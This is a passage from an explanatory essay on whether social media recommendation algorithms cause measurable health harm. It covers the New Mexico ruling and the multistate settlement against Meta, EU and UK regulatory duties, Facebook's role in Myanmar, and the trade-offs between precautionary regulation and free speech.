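If any use counts as exposure, no problem reaches 50 percent, and a teenager who relied only on these averages would lose under the doubling rule. If only near-constant use counts and causes all the harm, depression and disordered eating reach that threshold. The same evidence can support a state's claim about its whole population without settling an individual's claim.

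Ward's shares also look high compared with those in some of the better-designed studies. Facebook's arrival at US colleges accounted for only about 7 percent of students' depression, roughly a quarter of Ward's figure. Today's teenagers use several platforms with ranked video feeds, so their risk could well be higher than college students' was in 2005. But a single survey can't show whether heavy use came before the depression, even after adjusting for recorded differences.

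Meta's experts Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi testified that scientific studies had not definitively established that social media causes mental health harm. Another Meta expert, Justin McCrary, criticized Ward's analysis. The judge found that McCrary had presented the data incompletely and that the other three had considered too narrow a range of evidence. He preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including surveys, experiments, Meta's internal research and the testimony of people who treat children.

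A civil court can reasonably do that, because it only has to find a claim more likely than not. A scientist can accept the ruling and still think the 26 percent figure is wrong.

Some of the evidence concerned suicide directly, but none of it shows how many deaths Meta caused. New Mexico's adolescent suicide rate was 31 percent higher in 2019–2023 than in 2009–2013. A state epidemiologist reported that 27.8 percent of suicides among children aged 5 to 17 in 2020–2022 involved "social media/technology related concerns". A concern recorded in a case file may have been the decisive cause, one of many problems, or a symptom of something else. Ward's 22 percent refers to children with a risk factor for suicide, most of whom will not die by suicide.

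### From social media to Meta

All of Ward's estimates cover social media as a whole, so the judge relied largely on other evidence to link the harm to Meta. In 2024, 73 percent of US teenagers used YouTube daily, 57 percent used TikTok, half used Instagram and a fifth used Facebook. But educators testified that Instagram caused the most trouble in their schools, and two other experts testified that Meta's platforms specifically were a substantial or significant contributing factor.

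Under New Mexico's standard instruction on causation, a cause need not be the only explanation for an injury and can combine with others, which helped the state. The judge also followed a California case about lead paint, in which the court held that "proportionality is not a causation issue", so one manufacturer could be liable for a nuisance that several had helped create. He also applied the rule that a defendant must take injured people as it finds them, so the poverty, violence and abuse that already endangered many children in New Mexico didn't excuse Meta.

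The argument then turned to the platforms' design. Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the Knight Institute's guide to recommendation algorithms, testified that Meta could optimize for educational goals, give more weight to safety, and measure value to users over the long run instead of in very short experiments. His testimony shows that alternatives exist, but not how many fewer teenagers would be depressed under any of them.

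The court's findings on sexual exploitation also included direct evidence about recommendations. According to a 2019 internal document, 26 percent of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. An employee wrote in 2020 that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80 percent of the connections between adults and minors that broke the rules. The 26 percent figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the share of teenagers among accounts recommended to other adults. The 80 percent figure comes close to attributing exposure to a recommendation system, though some of those adults might have found the minors another way.

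The judge wrote that even without Ward's percentages, it was "highly probable" that Meta's methods of maximizing engagement would increase anxiety, depression and sleep deprivation. An injunction is meant to prevent future harm, so the state had to show that harm would probably continue and did not have to count past victims.

The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that the jury's $375 million is a penalty for past conduct, while the fund pays for five years of remedies. The state proposed 15 years, but the judge thought that would include harms that don't yet exist. The fund's size is based on the cost of a mental health program, so dividing it by the number of affected children wouldn't give the damage per child.

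The order also limits New Mexico users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. PBS reports that Meta has no deadline for introducing the changes and plans to appeal.

### The states' case ends in a settlement

A larger trial opened in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first of 29 states to try their consumer protection claims against Meta. The trial also covered all 29 states' claims that it had illegally collected children's data. The eight jurors were only advisers, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers would make the final ruling (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*).

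She never had to, because eight days later Meta settled with 47 states for up to $17.1 billion, and Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and that individuals and school districts can still sue. Gonzalez Rogers entered the judgment the same day, although she worried about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise their accounts, according to the Daily Journal.

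That case settled without a finding on whether Meta's platforms had harmed anyone's health. The payment reflects what each side feared from a trial, and Meta had said in a court filing that the penalties could be as high as $1.4 trillion. According to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026), about 30 percent of the money also depends on whether YouTube and TikTok adopt similar measures and pay a matching sum. The size of the settlement therefore doesn't measure deaths or illness, which wouldn't change with a competitor's decision.

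The settlement with Meta limits users under 18 to two hours a day by default and blocks their access from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the restrictions. It also requires Meta to offer these users a feed without personalization (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). Of these measures, that feed affects ranking most directly, but its effect will be hard to measure because users who choose it may differ from those who don't.

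An independent auditor will check whether the measures work. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Tech Policy Press that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, the public will see summaries but not the data.

### Risk assessments under EU law

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts duties on platforms before anyone has proved an injury. The strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, the companies that run them must assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks their services pose, including "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on public health, on minors, and on people's physical and mental well-being. They must also consider how their recommendation systems affect those risks.

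Article 35 then requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, which can include changing the recommendation system. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. To do so, it has to prove that the company failed in its duties, but not that a particular person died as a result.

In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the law. It objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations, and said that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these might harm users, including children. It also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night. TikTok rejected the findings. A preliminary finding gives the company a chance to respond and doesn't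 decide the case.

A company that writes its own risk assessment has a reason to find little risk, or to choose a convenient baseline. It could truthfully report that its ranking shows less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, as the 2020 Facebook experiment found, without checking whether a third ranking would be safer. Independent auditors review the companies' compliance, but they also struggle to judge the risk if nobody has measured the effect on health.

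### Access to the companies' data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. Detailed rules took effect in October 2025. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks the project, its independence from commercial interests and its plans for protecting personal data. Examples of such data in the rules include records of recommendations and the results of A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives users different versions of a feature.

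Those tests could be extremely valuable, because companies have already run randomized experiments far larger than any academics could pay for. But Article 40 covers data that a platform already holds, so it may not oblige companies to adopt Athey and colleagues' proposal to record the videos they decide not to show. It also doesn't cover death certificates or vaccination records, which may be easiest to link in countries with national health registers.

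Much of the early enforcement has concerned a simpler duty in the same article, to give researchers access to public data. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too difficult. That December, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers and partly for its paid verification badges and advertising records.

### Duties to children in the United Kingdom

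Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers health more narrowly but is more specific about children. Services that children are likely to use must assess the risk of children encountering harmful content and take proportionate measures to prevent them from seeing material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Since July 2025, the regulator, Ofcom, has expected services whose recommendation systems pose such a risk to filter that material out of children's feeds. Fines can reach £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

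An auditor can test compliance by counting what appears in a child's feed. This avoids the difficult task of proving that a video affected a child's mood and that the mood led to a death. But a company could comply fully and save very few lives if the videos it removes weren't the ones causing harm.

Most vaccine-skeptical posts are legal, and the British Act doesn't generally require platforms to keep legal falsehoods from adults. A ranking that discouraged thousands of adults from getting vaccinated could therefore be lawful in Britain. The European duty to consider public health is broader.

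Ofcom's early fines were mostly against smaller services. It fined the message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for failing to provide information, and a pornography company £1 million that December over age checks. Neither case concerned how a large platform ranks posts.

The Act also responds to a problem in Molly Russell's case, where her family struggled to get her data and this helped delay the inquest until nearly five years after her death. Ofcom can now require a company to provide information for an investigation into a child's death, including how its algorithms delivered content to the child. A law passed in 2025 added a procedure for preserving such data before the company deletes it. If coroners use these powers regularly, researchers could eventually compare what many children saw before they died, though they would still need the same records for similar children who survived.

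### Myanmar and responsibility for contributing

The violence in Myanmar in 2017 is the most serious case in which investigators have held a platform partly responsible for deaths. The army's attacks on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council estimated that 10,000 or more people died.

In its 2018 report, the mission called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and the company's response slow and ineffective. Its chair said social media had played a determining role. But the mission also asked for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence, so it clearly didn't think it had measured their effect. Later that year, a review that Facebook commissioned from the consultancy BSR found that the company had not done enough to stop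 people from using its platform to incite violence, and Facebook agreed.

Neither investigation estimated how many deaths were attributable to Facebook. The army planned and carried out the attacks, hatred of the Rohingya was much older than Facebook, and the military might have acted in the same way without it. An estimate would require comparing the actual death toll with the toll if Myanmar had had the same army and the same prejudices but a different feed, and no one has a credible way to work out that second number.

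The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding, distinguish between a company that causes harm, one that contributes to it, and one whose services are only linked to it. Under the principles, a company that contributes should stop doing so and help put the harm right, even if someone else was the main cause.

Amnesty International used this framework in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) and concluded that Meta had substantially contributed to the harm, because its algorithms amplified anti-Rohingya content and the company ignored repeated warnings. According to one internal document, more than 70 percent of the views of a video by a prominent anti-Rohingya monk came from a feature that plays a suggested video after the one a person has chosen.

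That is strong evidence that recommendations spread the video. But the document dates from 2020, three years after the worst attacks, and doesn't show what viewers did next. The case that Meta contributed to the harm rests more on what it knew and neglected to do. Activists had warned the company for years, and it had very few people who could read Burmese. Those facts are enough to blame Meta for failing to act, even if nobody knows how many lives it would have saved by acting.

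Proof of contribution is harder to use for compensation. If 10,000 families have a claim, a court has to decide whether each should receive the full value of a life, a share of it or nothing. Rohingya refugees sued Meta in California, but a federal judge dismissed the case because they had filed too late, and did not decide whether Facebook had caused the violence.

### Precaution and lawful speech

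The argument for acting before the proof is complete is that deaths are irreversible and even a huge experiment could miss 1,400 additional suicides a year. The companies also hold most of the data, so if a rule requires proof first, they benefit from not looking for harm, or from stopping a study partway, as Meta did with its deactivation research.

A rough calculation can include the uncertainty. If there is a 10 percent chance that a ranking causes those 1,400 deaths, and a change would prevent them all, each year of delay results in an expected 140 deaths. If there is also a 5 percent chance that the change would cause 1,400 deaths, perhaps by cutting isolated people off from support, it would save an expected 70 lives a year instead of 140. If the two chances are equal, the expected gain is zero and precaution doesn't justify the change.

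Restrictions meant to prevent harm could plausibly cause it. A chronological feed, which seems the cautious choice, increased the share of untrustworthy posts on Facebook. A rule against showing teenagers videos about self-harm could hide accounts of recovery. Restrictions can also achieve little, as Australia's age limit has so far.

Regulating recommendations can also restrict speech, and a count of deaths doesn't include that harm. Most of the posts that probably discouraged vaccination on Facebook were legal, and some were accurate. If a regulator can fine a company for recommending such posts but not for hiding them, the company will tend to hide anything doubtful, including early reports of a real side effect. If the law requires companies to reduce "harm" but defines it vaguely, governments could also use that law against their critics.

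American courts demand much stronger proof when a law restricts speech because of its content. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The Court found that the state's studies linking the games to aggression showed correlation at best, and that the effects were small. Much of the research on social media and depression would face the same objection.

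Rules about design have a better chance of surviving a court challenge. In 2025, a federal appeals court allowed California to enforce most of a law that requires parental consent before a platform gives a child a personalized feed. It blocked the law's restriction on showing children like counts because that rule singled out a particular kind of content. Meta later agreed to hide like counts from teenagers as part of its settlement with the states, so the courts didn't have to decide whether a government could require it to.

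A limit on overnight notifications applies equally to vaccine rumors and health agency advice, and a company can reverse it if it doesn't work. Regulators therefore need less evidence to justify it than to justify an order to demote vaccine-skeptical posts, which requires someone to decide which posts qualify. They could also have a company introduce a change in randomly chosen districts first and compare health records there with those elsewhere. People in the other districts would wait a few months longer for any protection, but the regulator would learn whether the change works.
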